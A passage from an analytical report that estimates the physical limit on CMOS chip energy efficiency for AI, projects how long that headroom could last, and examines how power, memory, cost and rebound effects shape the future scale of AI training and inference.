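- (2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> F/m) × (190 × 10<sup>−9</sup> m) × 3,000 × (0.6 V)<sup>2</sup> = 4.1 × 10<sup>−14</sup> J, or 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J
- (2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> F/m) × (12.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> m) × 30 × (0.1 V)<sup>2</sup> = 7.5 × 10<sup>−20</sup> J, or 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J

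The paper's table lists 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> for the wires. The second figure is probably a mistake, since the paper's discussion of leakage uses roughly 10<sup>19</sup>.

To combine the ranges, Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each input and calculates the result. They treated every doubling within a range as equally likely, and they let the inputs rise and fall together to varying degrees because the true correlations are unknown. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/J in FP4, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about five either way. Adding the midpoints of the two energy terms would give about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/J. The simulated figure is lower because in most draws one energy is much larger than its midpoint or than the other energy, and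 the larger one makes up most of the sum.

The H100 doesn't support FP4, so the comparison needs a conversion to 16 bits. A multiplier's energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so dividing the FP4 figure by 4<sup>2</sup> = 16 gives 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/J, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. One standard deviation either side gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

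Most of this headroom comes from using less energy per switch. At the midpoints of the ranges, a switch and its wire take 3.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, about 130 times less than in the H100, while the number of switches per operation falls only about threefold.

### How far the premises hold

Voltage has the largest effect on the result. Lowering it from 0.7 volts to about 0.25, the midpoint of the range, would cut the energy of a wire eightfold. Ho and colleagues cite research that found the lowest energy for a multiplier at around 0.2 volts. Below that, a circuit runs so slowly that the energy lost to leakage outweighs the saving. They also cite an argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current.

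Manufacturers are already close to that practical minimum. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* reports that the process improves performance per watt most noticeably at 0.5 to 0.6 volts. Fixing the voltage at 0.5 volts and keeping the other inputs at their midpoints lowers the limit by a factor of 2.6, which would leave about 80-fold headroom over the H100.

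The most optimistic inputs are not physically credible together. A 12.5-nanometre wire with the lowest capacitance, charged to 0.1 volts, would hold about a sixth of an electron's charge. Its energy of 2.5 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules is below Landauer's bound. Few of the simulation's draws combine values this extreme, so removing them would lower the average only a little. However, the upper half of the range deserves less confidence than the lower half.

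Memory is a bigger omission. The model uses the wire lengths inside an arithmetic unit, so the limit excludes main memory and even long wires across the chip, but the H100's 700 watts include its memory. By the partial-gain formula, if a tenth of an accelerator's energy went to memory traffic that never became more efficient, its total efficiency gain could not exceed a factor of 10.

At the estimated limit, an FP4 operation takes 0.2 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). Reading one four-bit number from the H200's memory, at the measured 6.9 picojoules per bit, takes as much energy as 130,000 of these operations. With DRAM stacked on the processor, the read would still take as much energy as more than 14,000. The 207-fold headroom therefore matters mainly for training and large-batch inference, and only if designers find ways to reuse each number far more often than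 they do now.

The conversion between number formats adds further uncertainty. Blackwell's speed-up of four to six times from FP4 is well short of 16. If the ratio at the limit were only four, the same FP4 estimate would imply 840 times the H100's efficiency in 16 bits. But the FP4 estimate may be too high, because it starts from a multiplier alone. Current chips also add up the products in 32 bits, and a plain 32-bit adder needs about 900 transistors, three times as many as the multiplier.

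The estimate covers only conventional digital chips that lose the energy of each switch as heat and keep memory separate from logic. Other kinds of hardware could in principle exceed it.

### Other estimates of the limit

Later work has mostly reused the 2023 figure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a central value of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/J and a range of 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, which is two standard deviations either side.

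*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much lower limit on efficiency. It puts the CMOS floor at about 100 femtojoules per operation and argues that chips are already approaching it. At 16-bit precision, this floor would allow only 7 times the H100's efficiency, which progress at 40 per cent a year would reach by about 2028. The paper cites Ho and colleagues as one of its two sources, but their estimate works out at 0.2 femtojoules in FP4 and 3.4 in FP16. The 100-femtojoule figure can't be a floor for four-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is already rated at 93 femtojoules per FP4 operation, including memory and control.

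*Exstill* (2026), a paper that promotes its own chip design, calculates a floor on energy use from the measured energy of existing circuits. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, the floor is 0.89 millijoules per token in 8-bit arithmetic. The model uses about 1.72 billion weights per token, which leaves at most 0.5 picojoules for each multiply-add. The limit from Ho and colleagues, converted to 8 bits, is up to 300 times lower. The two figures are compatible if the *Exstill* floor applies only to present circuits, in which case it will fall as manufacturing improves.

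### What manufacturers plan

TSMC's move from its 3-nanometre process to its 2-nanometre process, N2, gives one measure of how quickly the industry is approaching the physical limit. *TSMC Unveils the World's Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM* (Gianfagna, 2024) reports that N2 uses 30 per cent less power at the same speed, or runs 15 per cent faster at the same power. Semiconductor Digest dates the older process to late 2022, and TSMC scheduled mass production of N2 for the second half of 2025. A 30 per cent saving means 1/0.7 = 1.43 times the operations per joule, or a gain of about 13 per cent a year over three years. The Tom's Hardware headline gives 35 per cent less power, which would make the gain 15 per cent a year.

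Gianfagna reports that TSMC also advertises a more than 140-fold gain in energy efficiency since its 28-nanometre process, which entered production in 2011. That is about 42 per cent a year, far above the pace of the latest step, but the metric may be different. Bits&Chips' *Chip shrinking in the era of system scaling* reports that TSMC's chair predicted in 2021 that "energy-efficient performance" would keep doubling every two years, on a chart that ran to 2040. This metric divides operations per second by energy per operation, so a faster chip scores higher even if it uses no less energy per operation. If the 140-fold figure uses the same metric, neither number can be used to forecast FLOP/J.

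Longer-range plans show little further shrinking. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry roadmap, forecast that by 2037 the spacing between transistor gates would fall from 48 nanometres to 38 and the supply voltage would fall to 0.6 volts, while wire capacitance would stay the same. In the wire formula, these changes reduce the energy by a factor of only 1.7 over 15 years, or less than 4 per cent a year. IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* lists newer editions, most recently a 2025 update, which may have revised these numbers.

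Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that the Belgian research organisation imec also expects transistor spacing to shrink little, from 42 nanometres in about 2030 to 39 nanometres in 2038, with no change until after 2036. Density would still improve because manufacturers plan to stack transistors, and the basic footprint of a logic cell would shrink by a factor of 3.2. If wires shorten with the square root of that area and the voltage falls to 0.6 volts, the energy per wire would fall by a factor of about 2.5 by 2038. Even then, the transistor spacing would put wire lengths at the pessimistic end of the range that Ho and colleagues assumed.

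### How long the headroom could last

The table converts the estimated limit into time. It counts from the H100's release in 2022, and the last column covers one standard deviation on either side of the estimate.

| Annual gain | Basis | Gain in ten years | Years to reach 207 times | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Epoch AI's trend for leading accelerators | 29 times | 16 | 11–21 |
| 29% | GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic | 13 times | 21 | 14–27 |
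| 13% | TSMC's step to N2 | 3.3 times | 45 | 31–58 |

The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) has a goal close to the first row, inviting companies and laboratories to cooperate on a 1,000-fold improvement over two decades, or 41 per cent a year. Achieving that gain with conventional silicon alone would use up all the headroom, even at the top of the one-standard-deviation range.

The 29 per cent rate is a better match for the 207-fold headroom, because both compare chips at a fixed number format. The B200 came two years after the H100 and is about 1.6 times as efficient at 16-bit, a gain of 25 per cent a year. Nvidia made the B200 on a refined version of the same manufacturing process, so most of that gain must have come from the chip's design. The foundry figure alone is too pessimistic because it leaves out such design gains.

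Design improvements will be harder to repeat, however, because matrix units have already removed most of the control overhead. Over the next ten years, peak arithmetic at a fixed number format seems more likely to improve by 3 to 13 times than by the 29 times the long-run trend implies. At that pace, conventional chips would still be well short of the estimated limit in the mid-2030s, and slow progress in manufacturing would limit them before physics does.

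## From efficiency to the size of training runs

A chip that performs twice as many operations per joule could double the size of the largest training runs or leave them almost unchanged, depending on the binding constraint. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from a Stanford University group, treats a country's AI capacity as the smaller of two amounts, the power available and the power that its chips could use. Adding money gives a rule for a single developer:

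**compute rate = the smallest of (power × FLOP/J), (chips × FLOP/s per chip) and (budget × FLOP/s per dollar)**

If power is the tightest limit on a training run, doubling FLOP/J doubles compute, as long as the developer can get the chips. New chips that are twice as fast at the same power can replace the old ones one for one. If the new chips are as fast as the old ones but draw half the power, the developer needs twice as many to double compute and may run short of chips or money.

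### What efficiency saves when money is short

Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth of the chip's price, based on 2023 figures from Ho and colleagues, who estimated the limit for CMOS. Doubling energy efficiency would therefore save about 5 per cent of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity.

More recent prices give similar results. The table assumes 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour and equipment that runs at full power for five years. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The third row uses the cost and power that Epoch AI gives for Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The last row is a hypothetical cluster of Nvidia GB200 racks from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

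| Equipment | Purchase cost | Electricity over five years | Electricity's share of total | Saving if electricity use halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 alone, 2023 | $30,000 | $3,070 | 9% | 5% |
| H100 alone, 2025 | $26,000 | $3,070 | 11% | 5% |
| New Carlisle, 1.1 GW | $35 billion | $4.8 billion | 12% | 6% |
| GB200 cluster, 10 GW | $240 billion | $44 billion | 15% | 8% |

The saving is larger for a new site, because a site that draws less power also needs less cooling and electrical equipment. The $284 billion total for the 10-gigawatt cluster includes $90 billion for buildings, at about $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment. If the same operations took half the power and the building cost fell in proportion, the total would drop by 24 per cent, to $217 billion. The same budget would then buy about 1.3 times as much compute. This is probably an upper estimate, because some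 building costs do not depend on power and Nvidia would probably charge more for a more efficient chip.

### Shortages in 2026

Connecting to the electricity grid is slow. Works in Progress reports that the median wait for an American power plant has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Epoch AI gives a similar figure, over 55 months, for requests of 200 megawatts or more. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, a commentary, puts delivery times for transformers at four to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. It also claims that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellations.

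Some developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster at large scale.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also scarce. In its 2026 analysis, the IEA describes a shortage that developed over the previous six months and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Most AI accelerators need HBM, so the shortage limits their production. More efficient arithmetic would not ease this limit unless the processor also used less HBM per operation, which would help even without saving energy.

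Chip supply is still growing quickly despite this. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the computing power sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows by a factor of about 1.8.

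Capital is tighter than it was, but it doesn't seem to be the main limit yet. According to a June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The IEA concludes that companies can no longer fund data centres from their own balance sheets alone, which makes the pace of building sensitive to investors' expectations. However, an August case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

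### The dispute over American power

Many analysts think power is the binding constraint in the United States. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from that premise, and Hazy Research describes the United States as short of energy and China as short of chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also sees political opposition and permitting rules becoming more restrictive. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* quotes US Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying utilities can't get enough power for data centres. Anthropic expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and notes that US electricity demand grew by less than 1 per cent a year over the last two decades.

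Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives the main reasons. Energy is cheap compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. American electricity generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, and real prices have barely changed, which suggests supply could grow if buyers wanted more. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

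The grid may also have a lot of unused capacity, because utilities build it for rare peaks in demand. A Duke University study, discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, found that existing power plants could meet very large new demand from data centres. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 76 gigawatts if the data centres reduce their power use for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

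The argument about price is convincing. The racks in the 10-gigawatt cluster cost about $150 billion, so over a five-year life each idle month wastes $2.5 billion, while a month's electricity costs about $0.7 billion. A developer could pay several times the normal price for electricity and still save money if this avoided a long delay. But paying more does not quickly produce more turbines or transformers when factories are already at capacity, and Ostrovsky accepts that grid connections have been a bottleneck. The IEA also thinks bottlenecks make the most aggressive near-term forecasts less likely, though it sees more room for growth after 2030.

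Power shortages therefore seem to delay particular sites more than they limit the industry as a whole, and the memory shortage may limit it at least as much until 2027. Doubling energy efficiency would give a developer with a fixed grid connection up to twice the compute. A developer short of money would get about 1.05 to 1.3 times as much as before, and one short of chips would get almost nothing extra.

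### A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers rarely disclose these totals, so later runs may have been larger. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations on H100s in 100 days, with 40 per cent utilisation and with the chips drawing 40 per cent of the site's power:

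1. The H100's 16-bit peak is 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J, so at 40 per cent utilisation each joule that reaches a chip provides 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations.
2. The chips need 10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 1.79 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules.
3. The whole site needs 1.79 × 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ 0.4 = 4.46 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules, or 1.24 terawatt-hours.
4. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the site draws 517 megawatts.

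This takes about 295,000 H100s. The table repeats the calculation for newer chips and for a shorter number format. For the GB200, it uses the hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster, which has about 3.7 million GPUs and a peak of 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. Per GPU, that peak is more than twice the B200's 16-bit rate, so it is presumably an 8-bit figure.

| Chip and format | Number of chips | Energy | Site power |
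|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 295,000 | 1.24 TWh | 517 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 148,000 | 0.62 TWh | 258 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 132,000 | 0.79 TWh | 329 MW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 53,000 | 0.35 TWh | 145 MW |

Power falls by a factor of 3.6 from the first row to the last. The shorter format accounts for a factor of 2 and the newer chip for a factor of about 1.8. Utilisation may well be lower in practice. Epoch AI assumes 30 per cent in its own example, which would raise the GB200 figure to 193 megawatts.

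A run of this size is already feasible. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, all of its chips together could finish the run in about 20 days.

### Compute growth from 2026 to 2030

If training runs stay the same length and utilisation does not change, training compute grows each year by the growth factor of power multiplied by the growth factor of efficiency. For example, if power doubles each year and efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4, training compute grows by a factor of (2 × 1.4)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 61 over four years.

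| Growth in power | Efficiency unchanged | Efficiency grows 1.4× a year | Efficiency grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 16× | 61× | 256× |
| 1.3× a year | 2.9× | 11× | 46× |

Recent trends support the upper row for the largest runs. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, and Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The IEA's central projection is closer to the lower row. In that projection, electricity use by AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25 per cent a year.

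The two trends are compatible for a while because a single training run uses a small part of the total power. Epoch AI put the largest runs at more than 100 megawatts in August 2025 and estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. A developer can enlarge its biggest run faster than the industry grows by giving that run a larger share of its chips.

The middle column is the most likely for efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows 3.3-fold a year. Dividing this by the growth in power gives an efficiency gain of 1.4 times a year, the same as the long-run trend for chips. The right-hand column would be unusual. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes a 12-fold gain over the last ten years to better hardware and a further 8-fold gain to shorter number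 formats. Together these amount to 58 per cent a year, but little further gain is available from shorter formats.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which is faster than in any case in the table. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 625. Longer training runs explain part of the difference, as their duration grew by 26 to 50 per cent a year. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow to between 10 and 20 per cent a year, because many runs already take more than 100 days and developers want to use new methods quickly. If runs lengthen by 15 per cent a year and efficiency grows 1.4 times a year, compute can keep growing 5 times a year only if power grows 3.1 times a year, or 93-fold over four years.

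The cost would also be hard to sustain. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would rise 150-fold in four years. Growth will therefore probably slow from the fivefold trend. If runs lengthen by 15 per cent a year, the middle column gives growth of roughly 20 to 110 times by 2030, depending on power.

Most published forecasts of power demand assume faster growth than this. EPRI and Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that power for the largest training runs would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, but they did not model in detail whether that much power could be supplied. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues found continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, they concluded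 that companies could probably get the chips and the capital but might not find the power. Epoch AI has since taken a less cautious view.

Forecasts for the whole industry differ even more. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites research by RAND, an American think tank, that puts global AI data centres at up to 327 gigawatts by 2030. If they drew 70 per cent of that on average, they would use about 2,000 terawatt-hours a year, twice what the IEA projects for all data centres. EPRI and Epoch AI consider more than 100 gigawatts plausible. RAND's figure assumes that chip supply keeps growing exponentially, so it is better treated as an upper bound than a central forecast.

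### Training across several sites

A single site may not be large enough for the biggest runs. Meta plans to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at its Hyperion data centre by January 2028, more than any other site on Epoch AI's list. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site could complete about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in 100 days. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would need more than twice as many operations by then. Ostrovsky also points out that a 10-gigawatt run would need more power than the largest American power plant, which can generate about 7 gigawatts.

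Developers can avoid these limits by splitting a run across several sites. Epoch AI describes a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites near American gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of text. The sites then combine their adjustments to the parameters before starting the next batch.

The exchange has to be quick because it happens at every training step. The example model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, training takes 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days allows about 4.8 seconds for each. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, and sending 72 trillion 16-bit numbers at 6 petabits per second takes about another 190 milliseconds. The exchange therefore takes about 0.22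 seconds and adds at most 5 per cent to the training time.

This result depends heavily on batch size. The 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation, and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million. With batches that small, each step would take 0.27 seconds, and the same exchange could lengthen training by about 80 per cent. Faster links would reduce the delay, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would still add about 9 per cent unless the sites could keep computing during the exchange.

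Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the buildings. On a smaller scale, Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

Finding the power would still be difficult, and Epoch AI concedes that the plants in its example are unlikely to have that much available. Spreading a run across sites also creates more points of failure and requires permits in several states. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single sites where they can and to use many sites mainly for runs that need more than 10 gigawatts. For a forecast, the power and money available to the whole company therefore matter more than the capacity of any one location.

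### How many operations a capability needs

The forecasts above count operations, but better algorithms reduce the number needed for a given capability. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, the requirement would fall 64-fold in four years, with the interval giving a range of 11-fold to almost 800-fold. Hardware efficiency improving at 40 per cent a year would gain less than 4-fold over the same period, so uncertainty about algorithms affects a forecast of capabilities far more than uncertainty about chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, released by Ho and other colleagues around December 2025, combined many tests into one scale and found somewhat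 faster progress, though the result was broadly consistent with the earlier work.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues question what such averages mean. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured the effect. Their measurements and results from other papers explained less than a 100-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so progress for small models was much slower than the average suggests. If no similar change of design is coming, future progress could be slower for large models as well.

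So far, developers have used better algorithms to build more capable models, and training runs have kept growing. Hardware also affects the number of operations indirectly, in ways a forecast based on FLOP/J leaves out.

One way hardware does this is by making some model designs more practical than others. Transformers suit GPUs because, unlike LSTMs, they can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Large memories and fast links favour mixture-of-experts models. The 72-trillion-parameter model above uses only an eighteenth of its parameters for each token. Using them all would take 18 times as many operations, although the model would probably also perform better. A chip that is efficient at only one kind of calculation could lead designers to choose models that need more operations, which would offset some of its efficiency advantage.

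Training at low precision tends to take more operations, because a model trained with coarser rounding needs more tokens to reach the same loss, as one trained in MXFP4 did in Nvidia's experiment.

Developers can also use more efficient hardware to run more experiments. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs make up less than 25 per cent of spending on R&D compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer that used an efficiency gain entirely for experiments would not train a larger model at first, but it might find methods that let later models reach the same capability with fewer operations. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of this effect, partly because progress also depends on how quickly researchers think of ideas worth testing.

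## From efficiency to the scale of inference

A developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. The amount of inference depends on how much people and programs ask of the finished model, and its energy use is

**energy = requests × tokens per request × joules per token**

Better hardware directly lowers only the joules per token. It can also raise the other two factors, because cheaper and faster tokens encourage people to send more requests and developers to build products that use more tokens per request. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) uses 1.8 joules as a mid-range figure for one output token. At that rate, a 500-token reply would use 900 joules, or 0.25 watt-hours (Wh).

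### Energy per request

Google has published the most detailed measurement of a working service. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, CPUs and memory 0.06, and idle standby machines and data-centre overhead 0.02 each. The total excludes training, external networks and users' devices. Counting only accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres gives 0.10 Wh.

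To get this median, Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models, and takes the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. The result is not the middle value of all prompts. Very long requests can use much more energy without changing it, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably understate Gemini's total. Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google doesn't define a prompt precisely. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* reports that no independent party has verified the data. It still quoted the 2025 figure at least about a year after Google's paper appeared, which suggests that Google has not published a newer one.

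Independent tests give a wider range. Elsworth and colleagues list tests of the open model BLOOM (Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) and Meta's LLaMA (Samsi and colleagues, 2023). Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured several newer models, including the small Qwen3-8B on Nvidia's B200.

| Request | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | Servers, idle machines, cooling and losses |
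| Average ChatGPT prompt, June 2025 (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman) | 0.34 Wh | Not stated |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot, July 2026 (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 Wh | Includes a share of the energy for developing the model |
| LLaMA-65B, 2023 (Samsi and colleagues) | 0.3 Wh | GPUs only |
| BLOOM, 2022 (Luccioni and colleagues) | 4 Wh | GPUs, CPUs and memory, one request at a time |
| Qwen3-8B, one request at a time (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 1.8 Wh | GPU only |
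| Qwen3-8B, batch of 64 (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 0.15 Wh | GPU only |

Batching explains much of the spread. With 64 requests in a batch, the B200 drew 883 watts instead of 255 but processed requests about 40 times as fast. The 0.6 Wh estimate is higher than Google's partly because it includes development. A forecaster who models training separately should leave that share out to avoid counting it twice.

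### Heavier requests

Simple text chat uses too little electricity to explain the growth in data centres' consumption. According to TechRadar, the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026. If each user sent ten median prompts a day, they would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, compared with 485 TWh for all the world's data centres in 2025. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh.

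The IEA also finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and an agent carries out a task in many steps, calling a model repeatedly and using other software. If one request in a hundred used a thousand times as much energy as an ordinary one, average energy per request would rise 11-fold, more than cancelling a tenfold gain in efficiency. Those requests would account for 91 per cent of the total energy used.

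Agents also change which hardware does the work. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes how they split a problem into model calls, searches and checks, and cites Amazon's report that this is driving heavy demand for CPUs. A more efficient accelerator can save only a smaller share of a task's energy when CPUs use more of it.

### How much of the fall came from hardware

The energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Together these give a factor of about 32, leaving almost none of the reduction to be explained by new chips. The factor of 23 may include a change in which model handles the median prompt, since Google also trains smaller models to imitate its larger ones and serves those instead.

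Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* reports Google's claim that its 2025 Ironwood TPU is nearly 30 times as efficient as its first cloud TPU, from 2018. That is an improvement of about 60 per cent a year, though shorter number formats may account for part of it.

If energy per task fell tenfold in a year, and hardware efficiency improved at its long-run rate of 40 per cent a year, everything else contributed a factor of about 7. A forecaster who attributed the whole fall to chips would therefore greatly overstate the gains from the next generation of hardware.

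### Rebound

Economists measure how strongly use responds to price with the elasticity of demand, ε. Suppose the price of a token falls by a factor of *k*, and use rises by a factor of *k*<sup>ε</sup>. If the energy per token also falls by *k*, total energy changes by a factor of

*k*<sup>ε</sup> ÷ *k* = *k*<sup>ε − 1</sup>

With *k* = 10, an elasticity of 0.7 halves total energy use and an elasticity of 1.3 doubles it. When the elasticity is above 1, greater efficiency increases total energy use. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased England's use of coal.

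The formula assumes that price falls as much as energy does. This is usually wrong for AI hardware, because electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of running a chip. If energy per token falls by a factor of *k* and price by a factor of *m*, total energy changes by a factor of *m*<sup>ε</sup> ÷ *k*. The third row of the table below uses the costs of the hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster from the previous section and assumes that building costs fall in proportion to power.

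| What changes | Energy per token falls by | Price falls by | Total energy, ε = 0.7 | Total energy, ε = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price follows energy | 10 | 10 | 0.5 times | 2 times |
| Only the electricity bill shrinks | 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 times | 0.11 times |
| Electricity and building costs shrink | 10 | 1.7 | 0.15 times | 0.2 times |
| Competition lowers prices, same hardware | 1 | 10 | 5 times | 20 times |

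Hardware that saves energy but costs as much to buy as existing hardware therefore causes little rebound at either elasticity. Rebound would be much larger if the new chips also cost less per operation. A company short of power would use as much energy as before but produce more tokens.

Token prices have fallen for several reasons. Litowitz and colleagues cite a thousandfold drop between November 2021 and late 2024, from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens for the same benchmark score. In their account, better GPUs, shorter number formats, better software and smaller models reduced both energy use and price, while better training techniques and competition from open models reduced only the price.

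They argue that each tenfold price cut expands the market more than tenfold, and cite the growth in demand after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025. They don't measure the elasticity ε, but it can be roughly estimated from their figures. Worldwide use was about 10<sup>12</sup> tokens a day in mid-2024 and 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> a year later. If prices fell tenfold over that year, ε would be between 1 and 2. The IEA reports that major model providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year. With a tenfold fall in price, that would mean 50 times as many tokens and an ε of 1.7.

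Both calculations probably overstate the elasticity because they treat all growth as a response to price. Models also became more useful over the period, and the number of active users tripled. Many customers pay for subscriptions or for the newest models, whose prices have not fallen tenfold. Ostrovsky attributes the growth in energy use mainly to larger and more capable models, which attract more customers. Some of that growth would have happened without any gain in efficiency.

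Google's total electricity use rose by 37 per cent in 2025, according to Clubic, soon after the energy used by a median prompt fell sharply. The total also covers training, search, video and cloud customers, so the rise may not be an example of the Jevons paradox, though it looks like one. The 2010s are a counterexample to the paradox. According to Mytton, digital services grew rapidly in that decade while data centres' electricity use rose much more slowly, partly because companies moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud sites. He adds that AI companies already use such sites, so they can't make the same saving.

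The evidence doesn't show whether ε is above or below 1. A forecaster could reasonably try both 0.7 and 1.3, applying each only to the part of the price cut that the new hardware causes.

### Extra inference in place of training

Cheaper inference can make a model more capable without retraining it. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem several times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

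1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

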